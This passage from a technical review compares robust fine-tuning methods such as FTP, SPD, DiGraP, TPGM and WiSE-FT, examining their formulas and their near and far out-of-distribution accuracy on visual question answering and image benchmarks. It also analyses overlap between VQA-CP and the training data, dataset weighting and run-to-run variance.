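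LP-FT (Kumar et al., 2022) starts with linear probing and then trains the whole network from that point. This order is meant to avoid the damage that a randomly initialized last layer can do to the pretrained features early in training.

In LP-FT, the learning rate and length of the second stage determine how far the weights can move, because the method has no λ or radius. For ImageNet, Tian, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, trained the last layer for 30 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.005, then the whole network for 15 passes at 0.00002. The other methods there started from a last layer built from CLIP's captions. That layer is already a working classifier, so LP-FT had less damage to prevent.

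FLYP, by Goyal and colleagues, keeps the pretraining objective and places no limit on the weights. For CLIP, fine-tuning still matches images with captions, which are now written from the class names. Tian, Smith and colleagues note that FLYP performed best when combined with WiSE-FT, which contributed most of the improvement. FLYP would change little for PaliGemma, whose vanilla fine-tuning already uses the pretraining loss.

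### TPGM: a learned radius for each layer

Projection puts a hard limit on deviation. A layer can move freely within a radius γ of its pretrained weights, and anything beyond that is scaled back:

projected θ = θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ).

If a layer has two weights and a deviation of (3, 4), the deviation has length √(9 + 16) = 5. With a radius of 2, the formula divides the deviation by 5/2 and gives (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. WiSE-FT with α = 0.4 would give this layer the same weights. With a radius of 6, the deviation is already within the limit, so the formula leaves the weights unchanged.

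WiSE-FT would multiply every other layer's deviation by 0.4 too, while projection gives each layer its own factor. Projection during training also affects later steps, because each one starts from the projected weights.

Choosing the radii by hand is impractical. The ViT-Base network has 154 groups of weights, so trying just two radii for each would mean more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. TPGM, the trainable projected gradient method of Tian, Dai and colleagues, learns them instead:

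1. Take an ordinary training step, with no constraint.
2. Freeze the weights, project each layer with its current radius, and compute the loss on validation data. Adjust the radii to lower this loss.
3. Project the weights with the new radii.

For CLIP's ResNet-50, Tian, Dai and colleagues repeated all three at every training step. For ViT-Base, they completed ordinary fine-tuning, then adjusted the radii 200 times and projected once. In this second form, TPGM amounts to WiSE-FT with a learned α for each layer.

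TPGM selects radii that suit new ID examples, because its validation data come from the fine-tuning source, and it doesn't measure OOD accuracy. When Tian, Dai and colleagues added a penalty that made the radii smaller, accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet rose by almost three points and ImageNet accuracy fell by almost two. The radii learned without the penalty were therefore too large for the best OOD accuracy.

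They also offer a theoretical argument, for a linear model with fewer training examples than weights. Let a be the share of the deviation that projection keeps, and ε the distance between the pretrained weights and the ideal ones. The expected error is then at most

(1 − a) · ε · τ + (ε + a‖θ − θ₀‖) · τ⊥,

where τ is the average size of the part of an input that lies in directions the training data cover, and τ⊥ the average size of the rest. Keeping more of the deviation lowers the first term and raises the second. If the pretrained weights are nearly ideal, ε is small and there is little to gain from the first term, so a small a is best.

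The bound applies to any weights that fit the training data. However, plain gradient descent from θ₀ in a linear model never moves the weights in directions that the training data do not cover, so the term that grows with a would be zero and projection would have no such movement to prevent. The theorem is at best an analogy for deep networks.

### FTP: a radius learned from consecutive batches

TPGM is slow because it needs extra passes over validation data. Fast trainable projection (FTP) learns the radii from the training batches instead. Tian, Smith and colleagues report that FTP ran about 35 per cent faster than TPGM on average.

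The previous step moved the weights using one batch. FTP uses the next batch, which had no part in that move, to judge whether the radius was too wide or too narrow. For each layer it computes

change in loss per unit of radius = Σᵢ gᵢ · dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖₁,

where i runs over the rows of the weight matrix, gᵢ is the gradient on the new batch, and dᵢ is the row's deviation before the last projection. If the sum is negative, a wider radius would have lowered the loss on the new batch, so FTP widens it. If the sum is positive, FTP narrows it. FTP also needs g for the ordinary training step, so the calculation adds little work.

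The subscript 1 means that FTP measures length as the sum of absolute values. By this measure, (3, 4) has length 7, and a radius of 2 shrinks it to about (0.86, 1.14).

The setting κ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly FTP limits change to the pretrained model. FTP multiplies the sum by κ only when the sum is positive, so κ weakens only the signals that narrow the radius. The default of 1 leaves those signals at full strength, while 0 prevents the radius from ever shrinking.

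This makes κ = 0 the weakest setting, but the constraint still applies. Every radius starts at 0.00000001, and FTP learns it using an optimizer with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, so the radius can grow by only roughly 0.01 per step.

Suppose a row has 1,000 weights and each of the first steps would change every weight by 0.001. The row's deviation would then grow by 1 per step, about a hundred times as fast as the radius, and projection would remove nearly all of the change. The limit loosens later only if the radius catches up. Huang and colleagues used κ = 0 in their VQA comparison and suggest that this remaining constraint is why FTP fitted the training data less well than vanilla fine-tuning.

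Tian, Smith and colleagues justify the row-by-row limit, γ, with a guarantee about small changes to the input. If no element of a layer's input changes by more than c, the resulting changes in each output of the fine-tuned and pretrained layers differ by at most γc. Fine-tuning can therefore add only limited sensitivity to noise or blur.

This guarantee holds for one linear layer at a time and covers only small differences between inputs. Questions in the far VQA sets differ more than that, for example by asking for the name of a knot rather than the colour of a sofa, so the theory doesn't explain FTP's lead on those sets.

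### SPD: a penalty that depends on the gradient

SPD, or selective projection decay, is the alternative that Tian, Huang and Kira propose to L2-SP. At each step it checks every layer separately and corrects only those that meet a condition. The condition uses the inner product of the gradient and the deviation,

s = g · (θ − θ₀),

which is the sum of the products of their matching elements. If s is negative, moving further from the pretrained weights would lower the loss, and SPD leaves the layer alone. If s is positive, moving back would lower the loss, and SPD applies a penalty.

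A layer can keep moving outwards even when s is positive. Common optimizers such as Adam have momentum, meaning that each step follows an average of recent gradients, so a layer can continue in its old direction after the newest gradient has turned against it. SPD limits this overshoot with the correction

θ = θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀), with r = max(0, new length − old length) / new length.

If a layer's deviation grows from 4 to 5 and the condition is met, then r = 1/5. With λ = 1, the correction removes a fifth of the new deviation and returns its length to 4. With λ = 0.5, it removes a tenth, which leaves 4.5. A λ above 1 can shrink the deviation below its old length, so λ = 2 reduces it to 3. If the deviation did not grow, r is zero and the correction leaves it unchanged.

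This makes λ easier to choose than in L2-SP, because λ sets how much of the latest growth to undo, whatever the learning rate. Tian, Huang and Kira recommend starting with λ = 1.

SPD and FTP use almost the same inner product, but SPD uses only its sign and doesn't keep a radius between steps. If a layer's gradients keep pointing outwards, SPD therefore lets the layer move any distance, while FTP lets it move only as far as the radius has grown.

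### DiGraP: removing part of the gradient

DiGraP, by Huang, Tian and colleagues, changes the gradient before the training step. It treats fine-tuning as having two objectives, a low task loss and a small deviation. The gradient of the first is g, and the gradient of the second, half the squared deviation, is d itself. According to the text of the paper, the two conflict when g · d is negative, because a step that lowers the task loss then increases the deviation. DiGraP removes part of the conflict:

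new g = g − ω · (g · d / ‖d‖²) · d.

If d = (3, 4) and g = (−2, 0), an ordinary step would move the weights in the direction (2, 0), which is partly away from the pretrained weights. The inner product is −6 and ‖d‖² is 25, so with ω = 1 the new gradient is (−2, 0) + 0.24 × (3, 4) = (−1.28, 0.96). This is at right angles to d, so the step hardly changes the layer's distance from the pretrained weights. With ω = 0, the step is unconstrained.

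DiGraP learns ω for each layer, starting from zero, and the user sets only the learning rate μ for ω. Under the update formula, ω falls when two consecutive batches would both move the weights away from their pretrained values or both move them back, and rises when the two batches would move them in opposite directions. In practice, the average ω grew during training and then levelled off, at higher values for larger μ.

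The exact strength, ω, seems to matter little. Huang, Tian and colleagues tested this by asking PaliGemma what was shown in images from DomainNet, which covers 345 classes and six styles such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Average OOD accuracy was 60.4, 60.1 and 60.8 per cent with ω fixed at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. It was 61.2 per cent with a learned ω and 59.6 per cent with vanilla fine-tuning.

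### Opposite conditions in SPD and DiGraP

According to their papers, SPD restrains a layer when the newest gradient would move it back toward the pretrained weights, while DiGraP restrains it when the gradient would move it away from them.

The DiGraP paper also gives opposite rules in its text and its printed algorithm. The algorithm takes an ordinary step when g · d is negative and removes part of the gradient otherwise.

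| Method | Moving outwards lowers the loss (g · d < 0) | Moving back lowers the loss (g · d > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| FTP | Widens the radius | Narrows the radius, unless κ = 0 |
| SPD | No penalty | Undoes some or all of any growth in deviation |
| DiGraP, text | Removes part of the outward step | Ordinary step |
| DiGraP, printed algorithm | Ordinary step | Removes part of the step back |

The printed version would work against the method's purpose, because weakening steps that lead back to the pretrained weights would tend to keep layers away from them. The text, the equations and the paper's comparison with L2-SP all support the other version, so the algorithm box may contain a mistake. The paper alone does not show which version produced the results, so anyone who wants to use DiGraP should check the condition in the released code.

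As described, SPD treats steady movement away from the pretrained weights as useful learning and corrects only what looks like overshoot, while DiGraP treats the movement itself as undesirable. The two methods score almost the same on the near VQA sets, so the choice of condition may matter less there than the derivations suggest.

### What changes under LoRA

Under LoRA, the deviation from the pretrained weights is the added product BA, so staying close to the pretrained model means keeping BA close to zero. SPD and DiGraP both replace θ₀ with zero in their formulas and apply them to the added matrices. Neither method then has to store a second copy of the pretrained weights, as it would in full fine-tuning.

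L2-SP becomes ordinary weight decay under LoRA. Huang, Tian and colleagues therefore treat it as identical to their vanilla baseline, which already includes weight decay. That decay is very weak, though. With a learning rate of at most 0.001 and a decay of 0.0001, each step shrinks a weight by no more than one part in ten million. Over the roughly 35,000 steps of the VQA run, the total shrinkage is less than half a per cent. The VQA comparison therefore doesn't show how a stronger L2-SP penalty would have performed.

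Weight decay also pulls B and A towards zero separately, which is not quite the same as limiting their product. If both were single numbers, B = 1 and A = 1 would give the same product, and so the same model behavior, as B = 10 and A = 0.1. But the sum of squares that weight decay penalizes would be 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

Huang and colleagues also do not specify whether FTP projects A towards zero or towards its random starting values. The choice does not affect B, which starts at zero. For A, projecting towards zero would wipe out nearly all of it at once, because FTP's first radius is tiny, whereas projecting towards the starting values would leave them in place.

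They set α to 0.5 for WiSE-FT and λ to 0.5 for SPD. When SPD penalizes growth in a layer's deviation from its pretrained weights, this λ undoes half of that growth. SPD therefore slows the layer's drift but never reduces its deviation below the earlier value.

### Deviation and OOD accuracy on DomainNet

If a small deviation from the pretrained model were enough to keep a model robust, any method that achieved it should help. Tian, Huang and Kira tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on the clip art in DomainNet and measuring OOD accuracy on the photographs, sketches, paintings and quick drawings. They ran L2-SP and SPD with twelve values of λ each, including zero. The table shows some of the results.

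| Method | λ | Deviation | OOD accuracy (%) | ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.59 | 41.3 | 79.9 |
| L2-SP | 0.0006 | 0.39 | 41.8 | 79.3 |
| L2-SP | 0.001 | 0.34 | 41.1 | 78.9 |
| L2-SP | 0.01 | 0.14 | 37.2 | 69.7 |
| L2-SP | 0.1 | 0.03 | 14.9 | 27.3 |
| SPD | 0.5 | 0.48 | 41.8 | 79.9 |
| SPD | 1.1 | 0.36 | 44.0 | 79.9 |
| SPD | 1.5 | 0.34 | 45.3 | 80.7 |
| SPD | 2.1 | 0.31 | 45.7 | 81.2 |

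Under SPD, OOD accuracy rose as deviation decreased, with a correlation of −0.96, and ID accuracy did not fall. Under L2-SP, reducing the deviation from 0.59 to 0.34 did not clearly change OOD accuracy. Reducing it further lowered both ID and OOD accuracy.

At the same deviation of 0.34, OOD accuracy was 41.1 per cent with L2-SP and 45.3 per cent with SPD. This gap is too large to put down to chance variation between runs, because the four weakest L2-SP settings, which all left the deviation at 0.58 or 0.59, differed by only about one point.

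Two models can therefore be equally far from the pretrained weights and still differ by four points on OOD data. The effect of a constraint depends on where it acts as well as how strong it is. L2-SP produced small deviations without the benefit, so the correlation under SPD does not show that a small deviation is enough.

SPD makes a new selection of layers at every step, so the comparison doesn't show whether its advantage comes from restraining the right layers, correcting momentum at the right time, or both. Applying SPD's penalty to randomly chosen layers would help to distinguish these explanations.

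Tian, Huang and Kira fine-tuned CLIP on each of the six DomainNet styles in turn. Every time, SPD produced a smaller deviation from the pretrained model than vanilla fine-tuning and a higher average OOD accuracy. L2-SP also reduced the deviation every time, but its OOD accuracy was lower than that of vanilla fine-tuning in two of the six cases and at most 1.5 points higher in the others. After training on photographs, for example, L2-SP cut the deviation from 1.53 to 0.70, but OOD accuracy fell from 39.3 to 37.3 per cent. SPD cut the deviation to 0.51 and raised OOD accuracy to 45.9 per cent.

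SPD had lower ID accuracy than vanilla fine-tuning only on the quick drawings, where it scored 66.8 per cent against 68.7. Tian, Huang and Kira suspect that CLIP's pretraining data contained few such drawings. If so, the pretrained weights were a poor starting point for this task, and limiting changes to them is more likely to hinder learning.

L2-SP's poor results on ImageNet may partly reflect a penalty too weak to have an effect. Tian, Smith and colleagues used a λ of 0.00001 for ImageNet. In the sweep on clip art, this value left the deviation at 0.58, almost the same as with no penalty.

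### Which layers the methods hold back

Other experiments compare a single limit for all layers with separate ones. MARS-SP, an earlier projection method by Gouk and colleagues, uses one radius for the whole network, set by hand, while TPGM learns a separate radius for each layer. Tian, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ResNet-50 on DomainNet photographs and measured accuracy on four other styles. Average accuracy was 34.2 per cent with vanilla fine-tuning, which has no constraint, 28.2 per cent with MARS-SP and 39.7 per cent with TPGM.

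TPGM's advantage over MARS-SP was much smaller with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet images alone, where TPGM reached 36.9 per cent and MARS-SP 36.5. Tian, Dai and colleagues also found a small advantage over WiSE-FT on ImageNet. At settings that gave about the same ImageNet accuracy, TPGM led by 0.7 points on the shifted versions. Separate limits helped in all three comparisons, but by very different amounts. MARS-SP's poor result with CLIP may be partly due to a badly chosen radius, since Tian, Dai and colleagues found the method very sensitive to tuning.

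TPGM learned smaller radii for layers near the input and larger radii for layers near the output. Tian, Smith and colleagues saw the same pattern with FTP. The usual explanation is that early layers detect general features, such as edges, that are useful for almost any image, while later layers specialize in a task. TPGM's radii also shrank when Tian, Dai and colleagues gave it only a tenth of the DomainNet photographs, so the model stayed closer to its pretrained weights.

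Huang, Tian and colleagues found that DiGraP regularized the early layers of the model's image encoder less than the later ones, which looks like the reverse of the previous result. The two results are compatible because a radius limits how far a layer's weights can move, while the strength of DiGraP's regularization depends on how hard the gradient pushes against the limit. An early layer with small gradients may need little correction to stay near its pretrained weights.

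## Near and far results in visual question answering

In FRAMES-VQA, SPD scored 3.6 points higher than FTP on the near sets and 3.0 points lower on the far sets. However, about 70 per cent of the near difference comes from questions already in VQAv2, and the trade-off recurred in only one of three further experiments by Huang and colleagues.

### The main experiment

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on the VQAv2 training questions for ten passes. They added rank-8 LoRA matrices to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image and the question, and froze the layers in between.

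The table gives accuracy in per cent, and each average weights its datasets equally. The DiGraP figures come from the DiGraP paper by Huang, Tian and colleagues. They used the same training set-up and reported identical scores for the methods that both papers cover.

| Method | ID (VQAv2) | Near average (6 sets) | Far average (3 sets) | OOD average (9 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.42 | 45.70 | 20.10 | 37.17 |
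| Vanilla fine-tuning | 86.29 | 75.08 | 37.77 | 62.64 |
| Linear probing | 78.24 | 67.39 | 30.23 | 55.00 |
| LP-FT | 85.97 | 73.38 | 31.23 | 59.33 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.36 | 63.27 | 33.91 | 53.48 |
| FTP | 81.77 | 72.29 | 41.95 | 62.18 |
| DiGraP | 87.40 | 75.87 | 38.77 | 63.50 |
| SPD | 87.39 | 75.88 | 38.91 | 63.55 |

The methods rank almost exactly the same by near average as by ID score. Only SPD and DiGraP change places, and they differ by 0.01 points on both measures. Across the seven fine-tuned models, ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with near accuracy but only 0.39 with far accuracy. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

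The methods rank differently on the far sets, even without FTP. WiSE-FT was ten points worse than LP-FT on the near sets but 2.7 points better on the far sets. LP-FT almost matched vanilla fine-tuning on ID data but was 6.5 points worse on the far sets.

SPD improved on vanilla fine-tuning by 1.1 points on ID data, 0.8 on the near sets and 1.1 on the far sets. FTP improved on vanilla fine-tuning by 4.2 points on the far sets, but was 4.5 points worse on ID data and 2.8 points worse on the near sets.

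### FTP and SPD on each dataset

| Dataset | Group | Vanilla | DiGraP | SPD | FTP | FTP minus SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | ID | 86.29 | 87.40 | 87.39 | 81.77 | −5.62 |
| IV-VQA | Near | 94.43 | 95.16 | 95.25 | 92.61 | −2.64 |
| CV-VQA | Near | 69.36 | 68.56 | 68.85 | 67.93 | −0.92 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Near | 78.90 | 79.29 | 79.48 | 76.66 | −2.82 |
| VQA-CP | Near | 86.21 | 87.19 | 87.27 | 81.41 | −5.86 |
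| VQA-CE | Near | 71.73 | 73.63 | 73.52 | 64.14 | −9.38 |
| AdVQA | Near | 49.82 | 51.41 | 50.90 | 50.99 | +0.09 |
| TextVQA | Far | 42.08 | 44.12 | 43.56 | 49.12 | +5.56 |
| VizWiz | Far | 22.92 | 22.98 | 23.05 | 25.67 | +2.62 |
| OK-VQA | Far | 48.30 | 49.20 | 50.11 | 51.07 | +0.96 |

FTP scored highest on all three far sets, but TextVQA accounts for 61 per cent of its lead over SPD. Without TextVQA, the lead would shrink from 3.0 points to 1.8. The methods' scores after fine-tuning also varied most on TextVQA, from 29.6 to 49.1 per cent, compared with 18.8 to 25.7 on VizWiz and 42.3 to 51.1 on OK-VQA. The far average therefore depends heavily on how well the fine-tuned model reads text in images.

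VQA-CE and VQA-CP together account for 71 per cent of FTP's deficit to SPD on the near sets. VQA-CE is a subset of VQAv2 and VQA-CP is a new split of it, so neither contains new images or questions. The other four near sets contain edited images, reworded questions or new questions, and FTP trails SPD on them by an average of only 1.6 points. On AdVQA, the hardest near set, the two methods are level, and both are about a point above vanilla fine-tuning.

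FTP's largest deficit on the near tests, on VQA-CE, is a weakness on difficult ID questions. VQA-CE makes up about 30 per cent of the VQAv2 validation split and contains questions for which shortcuts learned from the training data give the wrong answer. FTP scores 9.4 points below SPD on these questions. For the rest of the split, the scores in the table imply accuracies of 89.2 per cent for FTP and 93.2 per cent for SPD, a gap of 4.0 points.

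Other training methods also have uneven results across kinds of shift. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduces nine OOD test sets built from questions with unusual answers. Each set tests a different possible shortcut, such as relying on the question type, a keyword or an object in the image. For example, a model might answer "tennis" whenever the image contains a racket. LMH, a method that performs well on VQA-CP, improved accuracy on only a few of the nine sets. A good result on one kind of near shift is therefore weak evidence about another.

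### Overlap between VQA-CP and the fine-tuning data

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made VQA-CP by merging the training and validation splits of VQAv2 and dividing the questions again. They grouped questions by type and correct answer, so all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They put each group entirely into either the new training split or the new test split, which received about a third of the questions.

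Some of those test questions must be in the data that Huang and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The VQA-CP test split has 219,928 questions, while the VQAv2 validation split has 214,354. At least 5,574 test questions therefore come from the VQAv2 training split.

The actual overlap is probably much larger. The procedure did not depend on which split a question came from, and 67 per cent of the merged questions came from the training split. If the proportion is the same in the test split, about 148,000 of its questions were in the fine-tuning data. Huang and colleagues list the test split at its full size and do not mention removing any questions.

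Memorized answers do not appear to have raised the model's scores. On VQA-CP, every method and the zero-shot model score within half a point of their accuracy on the VQAv2 validation questions. Rank-8 LoRA may have memorized few individual answers. Even so, because every method's VQA-CP score nearly matches its ID score, VQA-CP gives no separate information about robustness.

VQA-CP is much harder for models trained on its own training split. MCB, one of the systems that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues tested, scored 59.7 per cent when trained and tested on VQAv2, but 36.3 per cent when trained and tested on VQA-CP. A survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), lists as a limitation that VQA-CP tests only one kind of shift, a change in the usual answers to each type of question. VQA-CP doesn't test that shift either when it is used in FRAMES-VQA.

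Si and colleagues avoided the overlap by merging the same two splits of VQAv2, then randomly assigning 70 per cent of the questions to training, 5 per cent to validation and 25 per cent to an ID test. They took all nine OOD sets from the ID test, so researchers can measure ID and OOD accuracy with the same trained model without testing it on any training questions.

### How much weight the far sets need

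SPD beats FTP by 63.55 to 62.18 on the OOD average of all nine sets. This average includes six near sets and three far ones, so near accuracy has twice the weight of far accuracy. If the two groups counted equally, SPD's lead would fall from 1.4 points to 0.3.

The break-even point follows from the two differences. Let w be the weight on the far average and 1 − w the weight on the near average. FTP is the better choice when

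3.04w > 3.59(1 − w), or w > 3.59 / (3.04 + 3.59) ≈ 0.54.

FTP therefore scores higher overall when the far sets carry more than about 54 per cent of the weight, and it outscores vanilla fine-tuning when they carry more than 40 per cent.

The threshold changes considerably with the choice of datasets:

| Datasets included | Far weight at which FTP overtakes SPD |
|---|---|
| All nine | 54% |
| Without VQA-CP | 51% |
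| Without VQA-CP and VQA-CE | 34% |
| Without TextVQA | 67% |

There is a good case for leaving out VQA-CP, since it repeats the ID score. The case for leaving out VQA-CE is weaker, because a model that relies on shortcuts fails on it, even though its questions come from the ID data.

The calculation also assumes that users ask no ID questions. Suppose instead that a system receives only ID and far questions. FTP trails SPD by 5.62 points on ID data, so it would be the better choice only if more than 65 per cent of the questions were far.

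Weighting every question equally, rather than every group, would create the opposite problem. The far sets would get about 2 per cent of the weight, because they contain 13,219 questions and the near sets contain 579,294. Those counts reflect how the datasets were built, not what users ask. Anyone choosing between the two methods needs to estimate their own mix of near and far questions, which the published OOD average can't do for them.

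### Model selection

The VQAv2 validation questions used to select models include all of VQA-CE and, by the estimate above, about a third of the VQA-CP test split. Selecting on them probably had little direct effect on the near scores, because the validation split is so large that picking the best of a few versions can't raise scores much by luck.

More importantly, the procedure will choose a setting that keeps its ID accuracy over one that gives some up for a gain on far data. Huang and colleagues report a single setting for each method, so their results do not show whether SPD with a stronger penalty could match FTP on the far sets, or how much far accuracy FTP would have kept if it had fitted the ID data better. The trade-off is between two particular fine-tuned models, and each method may be able to produce a range of others.

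Si and colleagues argue for using ID data to select models, and criticize earlier researchers for using the VQA-CP test questions. By that standard, Huang and colleagues' procedure is sound, and their scores are a fair guide to the scores a developer without far data would get.

WiSE-FT seems to be an exception. Choosing α by ID accuracy would have given α = 1, which is vanilla fine-tuning, so the α of 0.5 looks like a default rather than a tuned value. The table shows that averaging the two sets of weights equally works badly here, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit from an α closer to 1.

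### Chance variation between runs

Neither FRAMES-VQA nor the papers that introduced SPD and DiGraP report repeated runs or error bars for these experiments. Tian, Huang and Kira first published the scores for SPD and most of the baselines, and the later figures match theirs to the second decimal place. Both sets almost certainly come from the same runs, so the agreement between the papers is not a replication.

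The papers also compare against different methods. Tian, Huang and Kira left FTP out of their VQA table, which made SPD the best method on every far set. The DiGraP paper includes FTP but omits SPD. Only FRAMES-VQA includes both SPD and FTP.

The standard error of the difference between FTP and SPD can be roughly estimated from the number of test questions. It is about one point on each far set if each answer is either right or wrong and the two models' errors are independent. The difference of 5.56 points on TextVQA is then far too large to be chance, and the 2.62 points on VizWiz are probably too large as well. The differences of 0.96 points on OK-VQA and 0.92 points on CV-VQA, a small near set, could easily be chance. Since both models answered the same questions, their errors are probably related, which would make the true standard errors smaller.

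This estimate leaves out differences between training runs. The nearest thing to a measure of those comes from Huang, Tian and colleagues, who trained DiGraP with five values of its learning rate μ, from 0.01 to 100. The OOD average ranged from 62.78 to 63.52 per cent, a spread of 0.74 points. Because the runs differed in μ as well as by chance, the spread is only a rough guide to chance variation.

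SPD's lead of 0.05 points over DiGraP is meaningless on this scale, and its lead of 0.91 points over vanilla fine-tuning is not much larger than the range. FTP differs from SPD by more than three points on each group, which is harder to attribute to chance. The trade-off in the main experiment is probably real for this model and these datasets.

### Repeats with other data and models

Huang and colleagues ran three smaller experiments to check their findings. They fine-tuned PaliGemma with LoRA on 10 per cent of the GQA training set, LLaVA-7B with LoRA on 10 per cent of VQAv2, and all of PaliGemma's weights on 10 per cent of VQAv2. In the GQA experiment, the only near set is GQA-OOD, and the far figure below is the average over VQAv2 and the nine other datasets.

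| Experiment | Near: vanilla | Near: FTP | Near: SPD | Far: vanilla | Far: FTP | Far: SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 75.08 | 72.29 | 75.88 | 37.77 | 41.95 | 38.91 |
| PaliGemma on GQA, LoRA | 53.97 | 53.15 | 54.04 | 47.77 | 49.25 | 48.41 |
| LLaVA-7B on VQAv2, LoRA | 60.07 | 58.49 | 61.98 | 28.67 | 26.21 | 29.98 |
| PaliGemma on VQAv2, all weights | 60.73 | 64.33 | 63.92 | 26.56 | 32.55 | 32.46 |

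The trade-off reappeared only with GQA, where SPD led FTP by a small margin on the near set (0.9 points) and trailed it by a similar one on the far sets (0.8). With VQAv2, FTP led on the dataset itself (1.1 points), on the average of its six variants (0.9) and on the average of TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA (0.7).

In the main experiment, where the model trained on VQAv2, SPD was 3.6 points better than FTP on the six variants of VQAv2. When the model trained on GQA instead, FTP was 0.9 points better on the same six datasets. The test questions were the same, so FTP's weakness on them in the main experiment can't be a general weakness on questions of that kind. It depends on how the test questions relate to the training data, as one would expect if the near-far distinction matters. However, the amount of training data also changed, and a run on 10 per cent of VQAv2 with the same model and LoRA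 settings would have made a cleaner comparison.

With LLaVA-7B, SPD beat FTP by 3.5 points on the near sets and 3.8 on the far sets. FTP also did worse than vanilla fine-tuning on both groups. The DiGraP paper's scores for each dataset show that FTP no longer had its large advantage on TextVQA, where it scored 33.9 per cent against 37.2 for vanilla fine-tuning. It was also five points worse on OK-VQA, and slightly better only on VizWiz.

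FTP trailed SPD by 5.6 points on ID data with both LLaVA and PaliGemma. On the far out-of-distribution tests, however, FTP led SPD with one model and trailed it with the other.

This experiment changed several things at once, including the model, the amount of data and the LoRA settings. Huang, Tian and colleagues used rank 4 with LLaVA and adapted only two of the four matrices in each attention layer. LP-FT reached only 28.6 per cent on the near sets and 7.6 per cent on the far sets, so some methods may also have needed different settings. FTP's lead on the far sets is fragile, but we can't tell from this experiment which change removed it.

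Some evidence suggests that the model itself can matter. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that existing robust methods based on regularization work with some model architectures but perform poorly with others. This conclusion favors the paper's own competing method, which it describes as independent of the architecture, but the LLaVA result is consistent with the conclusion.

When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all of PaliGemma's weights, FTP was ahead of SPD by 0.4 points on the near sets and 0.1 on the far sets, which is too little to rank them. Both methods beat vanilla fine-tuning by more than three points on the near sets and almost six on the far sets. SPD's advantage over vanilla fine-tuning was several times as large as with LoRA. This may be because LoRA already restricts how the weights can change, which leaves less for a robust method to prevent.

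The ID scores from this experiment are hard to believe. Vanilla fine-tuning scored 95.8 per cent on VQAv2 after training on a tenth of the data, compared with 86.3 per cent in the main experiment. Its accuracy on the near sets fell from 75.1 to 60.7 per cent, even though those sets include VQA-CP, on which every method had matched its ID score in the main experiment. Linear probing also gained more than eight points on ID data and lost almost eight on the near sets.

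Some validation questions may also have been in the training sample, which could explain the high scores. Huang and colleagues write that they sampled 10 per cent of the training and validation sets, but they do not describe how they used the two samples or comment on the scores. An overlap would also have affected which version of each model they kept. The OOD results from this experiment therefore deserve less confidence than those from the main one.

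### In what sense the results are consistent

Huang and colleagues describe the LLaVA and full fine-tuning results as consistent with the main experiment, because "FTP and SPD remain relatively robust models". This is accurate for SPD, which beat vanilla fine-tuning on the near and far averages in all four experiments, though its smallest lead was only 0.07 points, on GQA-OOD. The consistent results make SPD's advantage more credible than the main experiment's single run could alone.

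This description overstates FTP's robustness. FTP beat vanilla fine-tuning on far data in three of four experiments, and on near data only when all the weights could change. With LLaVA, it was robust only compared with LP-FT and WiSE-FT, which both did very badly. The finding that SPD is better on near sets and FTP on far ones held in the main experiment and with GQA, but not in the other two experiments.

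FTP also had no general advantage when Huang, Tian and colleagues asked models what DomainNet images showed, a test in which only the images shifted. With PaliGemma fine-tuned on photographs, FTP averaged 58.6 per cent on the five other styles, a point below vanilla fine-tuning. It beat vanilla fine-tuning by about a point each on sketches and quick drawings but was 3.5 points worse on clip art.

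With LLaVA, FTP averaged 43.4 per cent on the other styles, compared with 51.5 for vanilla fine-tuning and 44.3 for the zero-shot model. Because FTP did poorly with LLaVA on two quite different tasks, the earlier result is less likely to be an accident of the VQAv2 sample, though unsuitable settings for LLaVA could explain both results.

No one seems to have repeated FRAMES-VQA on newer models. Its main model dates from 2024 and LLaVA from 2023. Later models may read text much better before fine-tuning, and this skill accounts for most of FTP's lead on the far tests. *OODBench* (2026) reports OOD results for a newer family, Qwen2-VL, but uses different test data, including Cityscapes street scenes. A useful repeat would involve fine-tuning a current model several times with each method, at more than one strength, and leaving VQA-CP out of the near average.

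## Near and far results in image recognition and medical segmentation

The trade-off between near and far accuracy also occurs in image recognition and medical segmentation, but not in every experiment. On ImageNet, averaging the fine-tuned and pretrained weights (WiSE-FT) beat vanilla fine-tuning on far images in all six comparisons below. On near images, it ranged from 2.7 points worse to 2.7 points better. In medical segmentation, standard LoRA was the best of six methods on near images and the worst on far ones.

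### Near and far versions of ImageNet

Researchers who fine-tune a model on ImageNet usually also test it on other image collections that share its classes. Wortsman and colleagues used five:

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as sculptures and paintings | 200 |
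| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Objects photographed in varied scenes | 113 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified | 200 |

The studies discussed below do not call any of these sets near or far. Treating ImageNet-V2 as near and the others as farther is an interpretation, though it has some support. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) describes ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as the most shifted of the five. Wortsman and colleagues averaged CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a fine-tuned one. On images where the two disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot classifier more often on every set except ImageNet-V2.

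ImageNet-A fits the interpretation least well. It contains ordinary photographs selected because a model misclassified them, much as AdVQA contains questions a model got wrong, so low accuracy on it may reflect the difficulty of the images more than their distance from the training data. ImageNet-R is a better example of a far set because it shows objects in other media, such as paintings and cartoons.

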